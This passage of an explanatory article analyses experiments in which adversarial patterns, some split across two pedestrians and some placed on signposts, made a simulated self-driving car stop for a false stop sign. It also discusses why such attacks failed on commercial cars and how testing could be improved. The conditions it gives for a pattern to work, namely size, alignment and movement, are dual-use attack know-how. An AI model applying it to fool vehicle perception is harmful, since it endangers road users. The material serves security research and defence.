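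Position mattered because the two halves had to line up from the camera's viewpoint to look like one larger pattern. Size also mattered, because a large enough pattern did not have to move. In preliminary trials, the car stopped for a stationary pattern on a signpost and for a stationary pattern on an enlarged pedestrian, where the pattern was as big as a stop sign. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues give no success rates for these trials.

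They think movement helped by keeping the pattern in view for longer, which slowed the car before the junction. The number of errors does not explain the result. With the computed pattern, the agent reported a stop sign more often for the standing pair (25.8 times per run) than for the walking pair (22.3), but the car stopped only for the walking pair. Walking also changed the distance and viewing angle, and the agent reported far fewer pedestrians in those runs. The test cannot separate these effects. It also used a single junction, where the agent reported an average of six stop signs per run even with no pedestrians or sign present.

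### What a closed product hides

In a simulator, researchers can inspect each detection and see where it was lost, but on a commercial car they see only the display, which doesn't show why an attack failed. The detector may have read the sign in every frame because a pattern computed for YOLOv5 did not transfer to it. Or it may have missed the sign in most frames but detected it for long enough to store it. The system may also have combined several frames before deciding, or used a map. The memory test shows that three cars can store a sign, but not that this is why the attacks failed.

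For the same reason, the car tests cannot separate the effects of distance, angle and position in the frame. Researchers could run a better test by parking the car where the map shows no sign and only then uncovering the patterned sign, so that the system has no earlier reading to use. Repeating this at several distances and angles, with an unaltered sign and one carrying a plain patch as controls, would show from which views the system can recognize each sign.

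Even if the display is correct, however, the car may not brake in time. *RACF* (2026), which tests a defence against stop-sign patches, counts a trial as successful only if the car brakes and stops within a set safety distance, so a trial fails if the car recognises the sign too late.
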